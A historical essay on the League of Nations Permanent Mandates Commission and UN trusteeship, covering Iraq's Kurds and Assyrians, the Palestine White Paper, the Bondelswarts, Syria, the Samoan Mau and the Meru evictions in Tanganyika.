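The Commission received eight petitions from Kurdish chiefs, groups and individuals, sent between August 1930 and April 1931. Some petitioners complained of violence and intimidation at the elections in Sulaimaniya, others of heavy taxes, and several complained that the 1930 treaty contained no guarantee for the Kurds. Some wanted an independent Kurdish state, while Tawfiq Wahbi Beg asked only for autonomy. Britain replied that nobody had promised the Kurds independence or autonomy, that there was no general discontent, and that the alleged abuses were imaginary or the victims' own fault.

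William Rappard, who reported on the petitions, rejected the demands for a separate state as inadmissible because neither the Covenant nor the treaties with Iraq provided for one. He could not resolve the complaints of abuse, and wrote that he had never felt the weakness of the petition procedure so keenly as in this "jungle of assertions, denials and explanations". Since the Commission could not investigate, he thought it had to accept Britain's reassurances.

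Rappard was obviously uncomfortable. If the Kurds were discontented while Britain still had influence in Baghdad, he asked, would their discontent not grow once Britain left? He did not oppose Iraqi independence, and he spoke warmly of a strong state making voluntary concessions to a weak one. He proposed that Britain urge Iraq to be tolerant and that the Council pay close attention to the Kurds' anxiety.

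The Commission had also discussed stationing a League representative in Iraq to watch over the minorities, but its final report did not recommend one. Instead, Iraq would make a formal declaration of minority rights. Any member of the League Council could raise a breach with the Council or take a dispute to the Permanent Court, and minorities could petition the League. The Council settled the text in May 1932. The mandate ended on 3 October, the day Iraq joined the League.

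The Assyrians, a Christian people, were especially vulnerable. Many were refugees from Turkey. Britain had recruited Assyrians into a force that guarded its air bases and fought Kurdish and Arab rebels, and many Iraqis hated them for it. In the summer of 1933 several hundred armed Assyrian men crossed into Syria to look for somewhere to live. When they came back, they fought the Iraqi army at the border. The army then killed Assyrians across the north, including about 300 at the village of Simele on 11 August, most of them unarmed men. British officials put the total at about 600, and Assyrian estimates run into the thousands.

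Iraq had been independent for ten months when the killings took place. Nobody was punished for them, and crowds cheered the army when it returned. The League Council looked for somewhere to resettle the Assyrians, and several thousand eventually moved to Syria. Britain faced no consequences despite its "moral responsibility." In 1936 Bakr Sidqi, who had commanded the troops in the north, led Iraq's first military coup.

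The Commission was wrong about minorities and too confident about settled government, but more years of British rule might not have made Iraq any readier for self-rule. Britain had held the country together partly by bombing rebellious villages from the air, and its use of Assyrian soldiers had put that community in danger. The stronger criticism is of how the mandate ended, with promises on paper, no observer in the country, and a guarantor that did not want to be held to its guarantee.

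Britain also kept its power in Iraq after the mandate ended. In May 1941 it fought from its air base west of the Euphrates to bring down a government in Baghdad that it considered pro-German, and then reoccupied the country. British occupation troops were still in Iraq in April 1946, when the League of Nations Assembly dissolved the organisation and took credit for helping Iraq to "complete independence".

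### Palestine's two promises

Palestine was also a Class A mandate and, like Iraq, had been part of the Ottoman Empire. But in the Balfour Declaration of November 1917, the British government had promised to support a "national home for the Jewish people" in Palestine without prejudice to the "civil and religious rights" of its non-Jewish communities. The Palestine mandate of 1922 made this promise a legal duty. Britain had to secure the national home, facilitate Jewish immigration and encourage Jewish settlement on the land. It also had to develop self-governing institutions and protect everyone's civil and religious rights. Britain kept full powers of legislation and administration, far more than the "advice and assistance" that the League Covenant described for Class A territories. Trans-Jordan, east of the Jordan River, was exempt from the clauses about the national home.

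Jews were about 11 per cent of Palestine's population in the 1922 census. Any ordinary elected government would have had an Arab majority, and Arab leaders wanted to stop Jewish immigration. If Britain had let the majority govern, it would have lost the power to build the Jewish national home. This, much more than doubt about Arab capacity to govern, is why Palestine did not follow Iraq to self-rule. In 1931 the Commission welcomed Britain's plan for a legislative council, but Palestine never got one. Arab leaders had boycotted elections for an earlier proposed council in 1923, and a later proposal failed in 1936 after Zionist leaders and the British Parliament opposed it.

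The Allies had also failed to treat the inhabitants' wishes as a "principal consideration", which Article 22 required. In 1919 President Wilson sent two Americans, Henry King and Charles Crane, to ask people in Syria and Palestine what they wanted. King and Crane reported strong opposition to both a French mandate and the Zionist programme, but the Allies went ahead with both.

The Arab Executive Committee, which spoke for the main Arab organisations in Palestine, sent the League a memorandum in December 1930 calling for an end to the Balfour Declaration and the mandate. It argued that they violated Britain's wartime pledges to the Arabs, Article 22 and the Arabs' natural rights. It wanted a government responsible to an elected council, a halt to Jewish immigration and to sales of Arab land, and land for peasants who had lost theirs. Palacios, the Commission's most consistent believer in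 self-determination, handled the petition. He acknowledged the force of some of its arguments but classed the demand to abolish the mandate as incompatible with the mandate's terms, and he recommended no separate examination. The Commission's job was to apply the mandate, so it could not consider the main question for Palestinian Arabs, which was whether the mandate itself was unjust.

Zionists argued that Britain and the League had made their promise to Jews everywhere, not only to those already living in Palestine, so a majority of the current inhabitants had no right to cancel it. Jews had no state, and after 1933 their need for a refuge became desperate. The number of Jews in Palestine doubled between 1932 and 1936, from about 181,000 to 370,000, and by mid-1938 they were 28 per cent of the population. League officials noted that births had still added more people to the Muslim population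 than immigration had added to the Jewish one. Zionists could take this as evidence that Arabs were not being displaced, but it did little to reassure the Arab majority, whose share of the population was shrinking fast.

For years the Commission held that the two obligations were compatible. In 1930 it said that they had equal weight and were "in no sense irreconcilable". In 1936 the Arabs of Palestine began a general strike and then a revolt. A British royal commission under Lord Peel concluded in 1937 that the obligations contradicted each other, and proposed dividing the country. Fighting got worse, and by October 1938 the army had taken responsibility for public order. British officials told the Commission that 99 per cent of that year's rebels were Palestinian villagers, most of whom believed in their cause.

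### The White Paper of 1939

Britain changed its policy in May 1939. In a White Paper, it promised an independent Palestine within ten years, in which Arabs and Jews would share government. It also limited Jewish immigration to 75,000 people over five years, after which any further Jewish immigration would require Arab consent.

Chaim Weizmann led the Jewish Agency, which the mandate recognised as representing Jewish interests. In *The Jewish Case Against the Palestine White Paper* (1939), he told the Permanent Mandates Commission that the White Paper subjected the Jewish national home to Arab rule and made the Jews a permanent minority. The Agency argued that Britain had repudiated its obligations in practice while still acknowledging them in words. An unsigned statement in the name of the Arab Higher Committee also rejected the White Paper, even though the policy conceded more to the Arabs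 than any British government had before.

The colonial secretary, Malcolm MacDonald, went to Geneva to defend the 1939 White Paper. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Thirty-Sixth Session* (1939) records his argument that Britain had only shifted the mandate's emphasis from building the Jewish national home to protecting the Arabs, without reinterpreting the mandate. He denied that Britain was giving in to force, saying that the army had largely beaten the Arab revolt, but he said Britain had to respect the national feeling that had sustained it. He argued that if the mandate protected only the economic or religious rights of Palestine's Arabs, they would be the only mandated people without political rights.

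MacDonald also produced a message that Commander David Hogarth had delivered to King Hussein of the Hejaz in 1918. It promised that Jewish settlement would go only as far as was compatible with the "freedom of the existing population, both economic and political". The chairman, by then Orts, replied that he had only recently heard of the message. The League could not have agreed to it in 1922 without knowing about it.

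Frederik van Asbeck, the Dutch member, gave the fullest answer. He thought the White Paper was a new interpretation of the mandate, because it gave control of immigration to the party most opposed to the national home. Earlier British policy had tied immigration to the country's economic capacity to absorb newcomers. MacDonald replied that economic capacity had only ever been an upper limit. Van Asbeck also doubted that Palestine could safely become independent while each community feared subjection to the other, and he suggested a federation.

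Van Asbeck seems to have had the stronger argument about the mandate's text, which plainly required Britain to facilitate immigration. MacDonald's point about political rights was also good, but it was an objection to the mandate itself. The members could also see what delay and restriction meant for refugees, and Valentine Dannevig of Norway asked why Britain had barred some 10,000 German Jewish children from entering. An official answered that admitting them might have harmed the talks with Arab and Jewish leaders in London that winter.

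All seven Commission members present agreed that the policy did not match the interpretation they had always placed on the mandate, a finding quoted in *Palestine Mandate*, a newspaper report from August 1939. Four went further and said they could not call it consistent with the mandate, but the British, French and Portuguese members thought that circumstances would justify it if the Council did not object. According to an American telegram in the US State Department's records, the Commission instead avoided majority and minority opinions and referred the Council to its minutes. The published report does contain the split, so the telegram was either mistaken or out of date by the time the report appeared. The telegram also reports that Palacios was in Geneva but stayed away because of the new Spanish government's attitude to the League.

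The Council never considered the report, because war broke out in September. Britain went on restricting Jewish immigration while Germany murdered six million Jews, and it did not create the independent state it had offered the Arabs. In 1947 it referred the problem to the United Nations, whose General Assembly recommended partition. Arab leaders rejected this, and British rule ended in May 1948 during a war. In Palestine, as in Iraq, the mandatory decided when to leave, and its departure did not depend much on whether the people could govern themselves.

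### The United Nations drops the test

Syria and Lebanon became independent in the 1940s, long after a revolt against France, but most other mandated peoples were still waiting for independence in 1960. That year seventeen new states joined the United Nations, sixteen of them African. On 14 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, which forty-three African and Asian states had sponsored. Its third paragraph declares that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The fifth calls for immediate steps towards an unconditional transfer of all powers to the peoples of trust territories and colonies.

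This reversed the reasoning of Article 22, under which rulers could stay until a people was able to stand alone. The vote was 89 to 0, with nine abstentions. The abstainers included South Africa and every state that then administered a trust territory except New Zealand.

The Congo gave serious reasons to hesitate. Belgium had left that June, and within a week the army had mutinied and the state had begun to fall apart. By the usual count, the new country had fewer than thirty university graduates. But Belgium had governed it for more than fifty years and had chosen not to educate more. A test of preparedness rewards a ruler for failing to prepare people if that failure lets it stay longer. This is the best argument for the resolution, and it holds even if independence was likely to go badly.

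General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, though the International Court of Justice later treated this one as a statement of the customary law on self-determination. The resolution would not have settled the dispute in Palestine, because it did not define "peoples", and Arabs and Jews there disagreed about which people had the right to decide. The question was much simpler in Samoa, where New Zealand held a plebiscite in May 1961. Samoans voted heavily for independence, and the country became independent on 1 January 1962.

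## The Permanent Mandates Commission and three revolts: South West Africa, Syria and Samoa

Samoans had demanded a say in their government more than thirty years before the plebiscite of 1961. Most of the adult men signed a petition to the League of Nations, and the Permanent Mandates Commission rejected it. By then the Commission had dealt with armed revolts in South West Africa and Syria, where the mandatories had bombed the people they were supposed to look after. The Commission could not stop them, but it could ask for an explanation and publish the answer.

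### How the Commission worked

Mandatories structured their annual reports around a Commission questionnaire that covered subjects such as land, labour, liquor, schools and health. The Commission's members divided these subjects among themselves. According to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923), Lugard took liquor and the courts, van Rees took land, and Anna Bugge-Wicksell of Sweden, the only woman, took education. Harold Grimshaw of the International Labour Organisation dealt with slavery and labour.

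The Commission then questioned the mandatories' representatives. In 1923 Australia, New Zealand and South Africa sent their high commissioners in London, who had not run the territories themselves. Britain sent Ormsby-Gore, who had sat on the Commission the year before. Members sometimes had little time to prepare. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) mentions that Belgium's report on Ruanda-Urundi reached Geneva on 2 July, less than three weeks before the session opened. That summer the Commission examined eleven territories in three weeks and asked for future reports by 15 May.

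After the questioning, the Commission wrote observations on each territory and sent them to the mandatory, whose representative could comment. The observations and comments then went to the League Council, which could ask the mandatory to act on them, as it had in 1922. The League also circulated the observations to its Assembly, where every member state had a seat, and published the minutes of the Commission's meetings, most of which were private.

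New Zealand disliked the publicity from the start. Its delegate, Sir Francis Bell, complained in 1922 that the Commission had addressed its report to the public instead of the Council. The Commission's Italian chairman, Alberto Theodoli, agreed that the Council should see reports first, but insisted that the Assembly and the public should see them too. He worried more about a lack of interest. Of the ten delegates who spoke in detail about mandates at the 1922 Assembly, six represented mandatory powers.

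Representatives could correct their remarks before publication, so the published minutes were not a verbatim record. In 1923 two South Africans changed their remarks enough that the Commission had to soften a sentence in its report to match. Members accepted such corrections as normal but objected to complete rewrites.

### Who could complain, and about what

The Council adopted rules for petitions on 31 January 1923 (League of Nations, *Minutes of the Eighteenth Session*, 1930). Inhabitants of a mandate had to send petitions through the mandatory, but people living elsewhere could write directly to the Commission's chairman, so a campaigner in London could reach the Commission more easily than a villager in Togoland. The chairman decided whether a petition from outside the territory deserved attention and, if it did, asked the mandatory to respond.

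The Commission refused petitions that were anonymous, used violent language, repeated an earlier petition without adding anything, or raised a dispute the local courts could settle. It also refused any that were incompatible with the Covenant or the mandate. This last rule did the most damage, and the Commission later used it to refuse the Arab Executive's demand to end the Palestine mandate.

Rappard applied the rule broadly when Palestinian Arabs asked for a parliament. In his report, summarised in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Find Arab Demand for Parliamentary Government Against Mandate*, he argued that only the mandatory could choose the form of government, and that the Commission should not criticise the choice if it was consistent with the Covenant and the mandate. He added that a free democratic government would leave the mandatory with no powers and so breach the mandate. His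 colleagues thought this last remark superfluous and approved the rest.

People kept sending petitions anyway. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Fourteenth Session* (1928) list petitions from the Rehoboth community of South West Africa, from Syrian exiles and from Togoland. The League's minutes for June 1931 list others under a heading for those "rejected as not deserving the Commission's attention".

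Some members were dissatisfied with weighing a petitioner's letter against a mandatory's spoken defence, and in 1926 the Commission asked the Council whether it could hear petitioners in person in exceptional cases. The mandatory governments objected that hearings would turn the Commission into a court, with themselves as defendants, and in March 1927 the Council sided with them. In 1956 the International Court of Justice concluded that the Council could have allowed hearings.

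### The bombing of the Bondelswarts

The Bondelswarts, whose leader Jacobus Christian stood trial for treason, lived in the dry far south of South West Africa. In 1889 a syndicate obtained a concession over some 67,000 square kilometres of their land. According to Gordon, a missionary who knew the Bondelswarts reported that they thought they were renting it out. After a war with Germany, a treaty of 1906 left them with a reserve of less than 1,900 square kilometres. When South Africa took over the territory, they asked it for redress, but its officials would only confirm the 1906 boundaries.

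South Africa then took away much of what the Bondelswarts still lived on. In April 1921 it raised the tax on a first dog from five shillings to twenty, when a farm worker earned ten to fifteen shillings a month. The Bondelswarts needed dogs to protect their goats and sheep. Christian had people bring their dogs to the settlement of Guruchas to see whether they could manage without the dogs, and within about a week jackals had killed many of their animals. Officials brought 140 prosecutions over the tax, and more than a hundred ended in a penalty.

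A vagrancy law also let the police arrest anyone with no visible lawful means of support, which officials took to mean anyone with fewer than ten cattle or fifty sheep and goats. Pierre Orts, the Commission's Belgian member, pointed out that the administrator could use this law to make people work for a particular master. The taxes and the vagrancy law suited white farmers, who wanted labour.

The fighting followed an attempt to arrest Abraham Morris, who had led guerrillas against the Germans. Morris returned from South Africa in April 1922 without permission, bringing followers and guns. He handed his rifle to a police sergeant, but a crowd stopped the sergeant from arresting him. The Bondelswarts believed the sergeant had threatened to destroy them. As troops gathered nearby, officials then demanded that the Bondelswarts give up Morris, four other men and all their weapons, but the Bondelswarts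 refused.

Gysbert Hofmeyr, the administrator, personally commanded about 400 men with machine guns and artillery. Smuts sent him two De Havilland bombers from Pretoria, according to the Daily Maverick. Bombing drove the Bondelswarts towards the Orange River. Morris died in the fighting there on 3 June, and the rest surrendered a few days later. According to Gordon, more than 115 Bondelswarts men, women and children died, as did two people on the government side.

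Dominion (1923) reported that South Africa's own inquiry thought the administration should have warned the Bondelswarts and called on them to surrender before bombing them. Two of the inquiry's three members found that many Bondelswarts were living on the edge of destitution. The third, General Lemmer, thought the Bondelswarts were lazy and that Hofmeyr had acted correctly.

### The Commission argues over a report

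The League took up the case because Dantès Bellegarde, Haiti's delegate, denounced the killings in the Assembly in September 1922. The Assembly asked the Commission to look into them. The Commission had documents from the South African government but no statement from the Bondelswarts. Smuts sent Major Herbst, a senior official in South West Africa who had helped suppress the rising, to supply more evidence, but Herbst testified that his own government's inquiry was unreliable. He evaded the question of who had fired first, and Gordon notes that the Commission's members did not press him, despite their colonial experience.

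Their draft report set off a quarrel about what the sacred trust meant. Theodoli thought that the interests of the natives came first in a mandated territory, and that white interests counted only to the extent that they served the natives. He concluded that the administration had governed by force, in the interests of the settlers. Orts objected that neither the Covenant nor the mandate ranked the two groups, and that South Africa could rightly ask where the Commission had found such a rule. Lugard disliked any suggestion that mandates rested on a different principle from British colonies.

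Orts's view had some support in the mandate, which referred to all the territory's "inhabitants". But Theodoli had the better reading of Article 22, which provides for the tutelage of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", since nobody at the time would have described white farmers that way.

The Portuguese member, Freire d'Andrade, set out his dissent as a list of questions and answers. He found that the Bondelswarts had rebelled, and that they had reasons for discontent but not enough to justify rebellion. On whether the suppression was needlessly severe, he answered "Not proved." He thought Hofmeyr's action had very probably stopped the revolt from spreading. He complained, correctly, that his colleagues were passing judgment while admitting they lacked evidence. But only South Africa could have supplied better evidence, so on his approach a mandatory could escape criticism by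 withholding the facts.

Theodoli pleaded exhaustion and gave up the chair before the report was finished. He said his differences with the others were about substance, not wording, and left a statement of his views for the Commission to attach. Lugard cut many of the detailed criticisms on which local opinion was divided. Even so, the final report was severe. It named the dog tax, the vagrancy law and restrictions on branding irons as causes, and called the repression excessive. It said Hofmeyr could have prevented the violence by stepping in earlier, and criticised him for leading the troops himself, which left the Bondelswarts with no impartial authority to appeal to.

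South Africa's representative, Sir Edgar Walton, replied that the Commission had failed to understand the territory and that its report would make the natives harder to manage. In December 1923 the Council adopted a much gentler resolution. It attributed the affair to unstable conditions left by German rule and the war, and deplored the lack of comprehension "on both sides".

Very little changed for the Bondelswarts. Herbst had told the Commission that they hardly needed relief and that the men should look for work. They did not get their land back. Denys Reitz, a friend of Smuts, visited the area in 1925 and wondered how human beings could survive there. South Africa had halved the dog tax in April 1922, before the fighting, so the League was not responsible for the reduction.

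Hofmeyr felt obliged to go to Geneva in 1924, where he boasted of having freed Christian and made him a salaried headman. In fact he had rejected an appeal for clemency from the Anti-Slavery Society, a British campaign group. Two weeks later Smuts ordered Christian's release as part of the general amnesty to mark a royal visit. The release ended most of the League's interest in the case.

### Damascus and the session in Rome

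France governed Syria with a succession of generals and a large garrison. In the mountains south of Damascus, the French officer Gabriel Carbillet tried to remake the society of the Druze, a religious minority, and used forced labour to build roads. When Druze leaders complained, the high commissioner, General Maurice Sarrail, invited several of them to Damascus and arrested them. In July 1925 the Druze rose under Sultan al-Atrash and soon routed a French column. Nationalists from Damascus joined them, and the revolt spread across much of the country.

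Rebels entered Damascus on 18 October. The French pulled their troops out of the old city and bombarded it for two days with artillery and aircraft, destroying whole streets of houses and markets. They stopped after the city's notables agreed to pay a collective fine. Most estimates put the dead at close to 1,500, though the French gave a far lower figure.

The Commission was meeting in Geneva that month, but France's annual report on Syria covered the previous year and was useless as a guide to what was happening. According to the League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission, 7th Session* (1925), the Commission told the French representative that it was following events "with the greatest interest and anxiety". It postponed discussion until France could produce a special report. France recalled Sarrail at the end of October and replaced him with a civilian, the senator Henry de Jouvenel.

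The special session met in Rome from 16 February to 6 March 1926 (League of Nations, 1926). France sent Robert de Caix, the senior civilian official in its Syrian administration until 1923, to defend a system he had helped to design. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported from the opening that the Syro-Palestinian Congress, an organisation of Arab nationalists in exile, had petitioned for France to give up the mandate. The 1923 rules did not allow petitions to ask for this.

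The report that followed criticised France's earlier administration, especially its lack of continuity. Syria had had five high commissioners between 1919 and 1925, not counting acting ones, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (1926). The criticism was fair, but it concerned how well France had managed Syria. The Commission did not question the mandate itself, although the petitioners were asking whether France should be there.

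The Council discussed the report in March 1926. When the question of answering the Congress's petition came up, Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, proposed leaving it to a later meeting, and the Council agreed, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *League Council Postpones Reply to Petition of Syrio-palestine Congress* (1926). Chamberlain's government held mandates in Palestine, Iraq and Africa and had little reason to encourage such petitions.

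French forces bombarded Damascus again in May, hitting the Maydan quarter in the south of the city and killing hundreds more people. De Jouvenel then appeared before the Commission. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, members accused him of ignoring the Council's instructions by demanding unconditional surrender from rebels who had repeatedly offered peace. They also accused his administration of censoring the Commission's Rome report in Syria.

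France crushed the revolt by 1927, after at least 6,000 Syrians had died. It then relied more on negotiating with urban politicians and held elections in 1928, but it stayed for almost two more decades. The revolt and its cost explain this shift at least as well as anything the Commission wrote. The timing of the second bombardment suggests that the Rome report did not restrain the French army.

### Samoa's petition

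New Zealand had lost the trust of many Samoans before it received its mandate. In November 1918 its military administrator let passengers land at Apia, the capital, from a ship with influenza on board. The epidemic killed about 8,500 people, more than a fifth of the population. American Samoa, just to the east, imposed a quarantine and had no deaths.

George Richardson, a general who became administrator in 1923, thought he understood Samoans and wanted to improve them. He tried to divide family land into individual holdings and restricted the exchange of fine mats, which was central to Samoan ceremonies. He also banished chiefs from their villages and took away their titles without trial. In 1926 and 1927 his opponents formed a movement called the Mau, a word for a firmly held opinion. Olaf Nelson, a rich trader with a Swedish father and a Samoan mother, was its best-known organiser.

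The Mau was peaceful and very effective. Its members stopped paying taxes, ignored officials and ran their own police. New Zealand held a royal commission, which supported Richardson, and then exiled Nelson and two other men. Early in 1928 it arrested about 400 of the Mau's supporters but had nowhere to hold them.

Nelson took the case to Geneva that summer. Nearly 8,000 Samoans had signed the Mau's petition. The territory had only about 40,000 Samoans, including women and children, so this was most of the grown men. Short of a vote, it is hard to think of better evidence of what a mandated people wanted. The Commission refused to hear Nelson but heard Richardson, who had just left his post and came to Geneva to represent New Zealand.

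Although it had thousands of signatures in front of it, the Commission rejected the petition and blamed the trouble largely on Nelson and a few others. Pedersen says in the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview that Palacios was the only member to recognise the Mau as much the same kind of movement as those that had created new states in the Baltic and the Balkans.

On 28 December 1929 the Mau marched along the Apia waterfront to welcome home one of the exiles. When police tried to arrest a wanted man in the procession, a fight broke out, and the police fired revolvers into the crowd. Other police then fired rifles and a machine gun from the police station. The crowd killed one New Zealand constable, and as many as eleven Samoans died, including Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III, a high chief who led the Mau. He was calling for peace when the police shot him, and before he died the next day he asked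 his followers not to avenge him.

New Zealand outlawed the Mau and sent sailors and police to hunt its men through the bush until a truce in March 1930. That November the Commission reviewed New Zealand's report for the year of the shootings under its usual headings. The headings in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Nineteenth Session* (1930) include the liquor traffic, Chinese labour, public health and the police. New Zealand kept its mandate and did not change its policy.

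New Zealand's voters brought the change by electing a Labour government in 1935. The next year it sent a goodwill mission to Samoa, recognised the Mau as a lawful movement and let Nelson come home from a second exile. In 2002 another Labour prime minister, Helen Clark, apologised to Samoa for the epidemic, the shootings and the banishment of its chiefs.

### Did the scrutiny make any difference?

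In its 1945 study of the mandates, the League of Nations concluded that supervision had worked. It wrote that under "the searchlight of public opinion", the mandatories and the League's organs had generally kept the promises made to the natives. It also claimed that the exchange of information had raised standards in ordinary colonies. League officials were assessing their own work and had good reason to be generous.

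Pedersen reached a different conclusion in *The Guardians*. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview, she says that the mandates were not, as a rule, governed better than colonies or even differently from them, though they varied a great deal. She thinks the system's main effect was to make colonial government a subject of international argument. Mandatories had to explain themselves publicly in the language of the trust, so critics could hold them to it. She argues that the results surprised the system's designers. A short Publishers Weekly review of the book quotes her description of the League as a structure for "mobilization, protest, and claim-making".

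The historian Marcus Payk accepts this in his 2017 review of *The Guardians*. He writes that the mandatories became "captives of their own pretense", and gives the example of Samoa, where New Zealand struggled to present bad government as kindly guardianship. The headline summary of Niamh Gallagher (2015), in *The Guardians*, goes a bit further and credits the Commission with "chipping away at imperial rule".

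In *A World Made Safe for Empire*, Udi Greenberg admires Pedersen's research but asks whether the performances in Geneva mattered to anyone except a few anxious diplomats. Van Rees spent months working out the Commission's legal authority while colonial officers ignored him and went on killing. Greenberg suggests that empires put up with the criticism because the Commission could not make them change their policies, but its approval could make their rule look legitimate to other Europeans.

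I think Samoa before 1935 supports Greenberg more than Payk, since embarrassment did not stop New Zealand from exiling, arresting and shooting its opponents. The Commission's decision even helped New Zealand, which could then say that an international body had examined the Mau's complaints and dismissed them.

Some of the Commission's objections did succeed. In one case, Britain and Belgium had drawn the border between Tanganyika and Ruanda to leave Britain a railway route, which cut the district of Gisaka off from the Rwandan kingdom. The Commission objected in 1922, the Council passed its objection on, and Britain gave the district up. Theodoli told his colleagues in July 1923 that the result was very satisfactory. But Britain gave the land to Belgium, a fellow mandatory that had wanted it all along, rather than to the people who lived there.

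Another concerned forced labour and famine in Ruanda at the end of the 1920s. Greenberg writes that Belgium defended compulsory work to the Commission as training in the discipline that self-rule would require, and that the work led to starvation. After criticism from Geneva, Belgium provided some food, which mattered to people who were starving, but it changed the policy less than the Commission wanted.

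Pedersen found the clearest evidence of the League's influence in Hong Kong, which was an ordinary colony and not a mandate. She compared League and British files on child slavery there and concluded that Britain had legislated partly to keep the League from interfering. This evidence is stronger than anything in the Commission's minutes because it shows what officials said to each other in private. She warns that the League's archives are misleading when read alone, because they are full of public debate while the real bargaining often happened off the record.

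Scrutiny seems to have worked best where a concession was easy to make and did not threaten the mandatory's control. Britain could lose Gisaka, and Belgium could send food, without putting their authority in doubt. The Bondelswarts, the Syrian rebels and the Mau all challenged the mandatory's authority, and most of the Commission agreed with the mandatory on that question.

Publicity also depended on rivalry between states. Germany joined the League in 1926 and had a member on the Commission from 1927. It had lost its colonies and wanted to stop anyone else from annexing them, so it insisted that the mandatories follow Article 22 to the letter. The Assembly debated the Commission's reports every year, and newspapers covered the debates. Germany left the League in 1933, and from 1934 only the Council reviewed the Commission's work. Pedersen says that supervision then became largely routine,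 except when something as big as the Arab revolt in Palestine made the news.

Some of the unintended effects were bad for the inhabitants. To win approval for its early exit from Iraq, Britain had to offer Germany and Italy a share in Iraqi oil. Greenberg thinks other empires learned from this to give up sovereignty while keeping the bases and the companies. He probably gives the Commission too much credit, since Britain had already tried something similar in Egypt in 1922, and the United States had in Cuba before that.

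The published record also reached readers the League's founders did not have in mind. Several Black American scholars at Howard University studied the mandates in the 1920s and 1930s, and were more interested in how territories could become independent than in good colonial administration. One of them, Ralph Bunche, compared French colonies with French mandates in his doctoral dissertation to see what difference League supervision made. In 1945 he helped draft the trusteeship chapters of the United Nations Charter, and he then ran the UN division responsible for the trust territories.

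## Tanganyika and Cameroon: petitions and visiting missions under the United Nations

When Olaf Nelson took the Mau's petition to Geneva in 1928, the Permanent Mandates Commission refused to hear him. The United Nations might well have let him speak. People in trust territories could write to it directly, ask for a hearing in New York, or hand petitions to the visiting missions that the Trusteeship Council sent to each region about every three years.

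### From letter to resolution

The UN Secretariat numbered and translated each petition and circulated it to the Council's members. The administering authority replied in writing, and the Secretariat prepared a working paper on the complaint and the reply. From March 1952, a Standing Committee on Petitions then questioned an official from the territory and drafted a resolution for the Council. A United Nations index lists the committee's members that year as Australia, China, El Salvador, New Zealand, the Soviet Union and the United States. Three of the six administered trust territories, the same proportion as on the Council.

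This procedure suited specific complaints, such as a beating or a lost farm. The Council seldom adopted a separate resolution on a petition for independence, and usually considered it with the territory's annual report.

Petitioners who had no success with the Council could try the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with trusteeship. Every member state sat on it, so the administering states were heavily outnumbered. But a resolution on trusteeship then needed a two-thirds majority in the full Assembly.

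A visiting mission usually had four members, two of them from administering states. The administering authority's officials planned the route, and the authority could comment on the mission's report before the Council debated it. The Council put off its debate on one early report by a session because the authority's comments were not ready.

### The Meru case

About 38,000 Meru lived on and around Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika. In 1947 a British judge named Wilson proposed giving some European farms in the area to Africans and turning the country around Ngare-Nanyuki, north-east of the mountain, into a single block for cattle ranching. The Meru counted 3,000 of their people living there, and they had bought two of its farms back from German settlers. The government wanted them to move downhill to Kingori, where it promised piped water, cattle dips and better soil.

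They refused to go and appealed to the colonial secretary in London, who turned them down, and then to the United Nations. Fenner Brockway, a Labour MP quoted in Hansard (1952), told the House of Commons that a UN mission had seen advantages in the move but advised against eviction because Africans opposed it. The government evicted them anyway in November 1951, before the Council had considered their petition.

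Britain's reply to the petition, printed in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika* (1952), is dated 22 December 1951. The evictions were largely over by then, but Britain described the move as still to come. It argued that the Meru as a whole were gaining land, and that it could not now let one section back out of "their part of the bargain". It suggested that the Council take no action.

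The Council heard the Meru's representatives in July 1952 and passed a resolution (text in Hansard, 1952). It regretted the forcible eviction and urged Britain to pay generous compensation. It also laid down the principle that future schemes should not move a settled African community without a clear expression of its collective consent. But the Council accepted that this scheme benefited most Africans in the area, and did not ask Britain to return the land. It recommended more education to convince the Meru that moving was desirable.

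The Meru Citizens Union next took its case to the General Assembly. Belgium opposed a hearing, arguing that the Assembly had not yet decided in principle whether its committees should hear petitioners, according to the UN General Assembly. The Fourth Committee heard the Union anyway, represented by Kirilo Japhet, a former teacher and medical assistant, and its lawyer, Earle Seaton. The UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952) records delegates questioning Japhet for most of the morning of 1 December.

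Japhet said the government had announced the sale of about 78,000 acres to thirteen Europeans, which is about 6,000 acres each. He said Ngare-Nanyuki had a river, while Kingori had none and was full of mosquitoes and tsetse fly. Officials had justified destroying the Meru's houses by saying the houses were unfit to live in, but they had also destroyed a church that cost 18,000 shillings to build.

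Delegates asked why the Meru had not gone to court. Japhet replied that a judge could not have intervened because the government had prepared a law in October 1951 to authorise the removal. He added that the governor was the legal trustee of all African land and therefore its owner. When Pakistan's delegate asked whether the governor was trustee of European land too, Japhet said Africans knew only that theirs could be taken away. He mentioned one European, a Mrs Thomasius, who had lost a farm she was living on when the government returned it to the Meru. The High Court in Dar es Salaam had awarded her compensation.

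Britain's representative, Mathieson, admitted that Japhet and Seaton's answers were "largely accurate". He put the number of people affected at 1,500 rather than 3,000, and pointed out that the Arusha and Meru tribes had grown from 33,000 people in 1921 to 56,000 in 1946. He argued that more land had to be found for them, that all of it had to be used better, and that ranching depended more on money and skill than on people. He accused the petitioners of "stubborn conservatism" and said Europeans had given up more land than Africans.

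That last claim seems to contradict Britain's earlier reply, which listed 11,196 acres of estates and mission land that the tribe would receive, though Mathieson may have been counting land elsewhere in the scheme. Britain was also developing 159,000 acres at Kingori, but Japhet said the Meru had always reserved Kingori for their future use. If so, part of the land Britain offered as compensation already belonged to the Meru.

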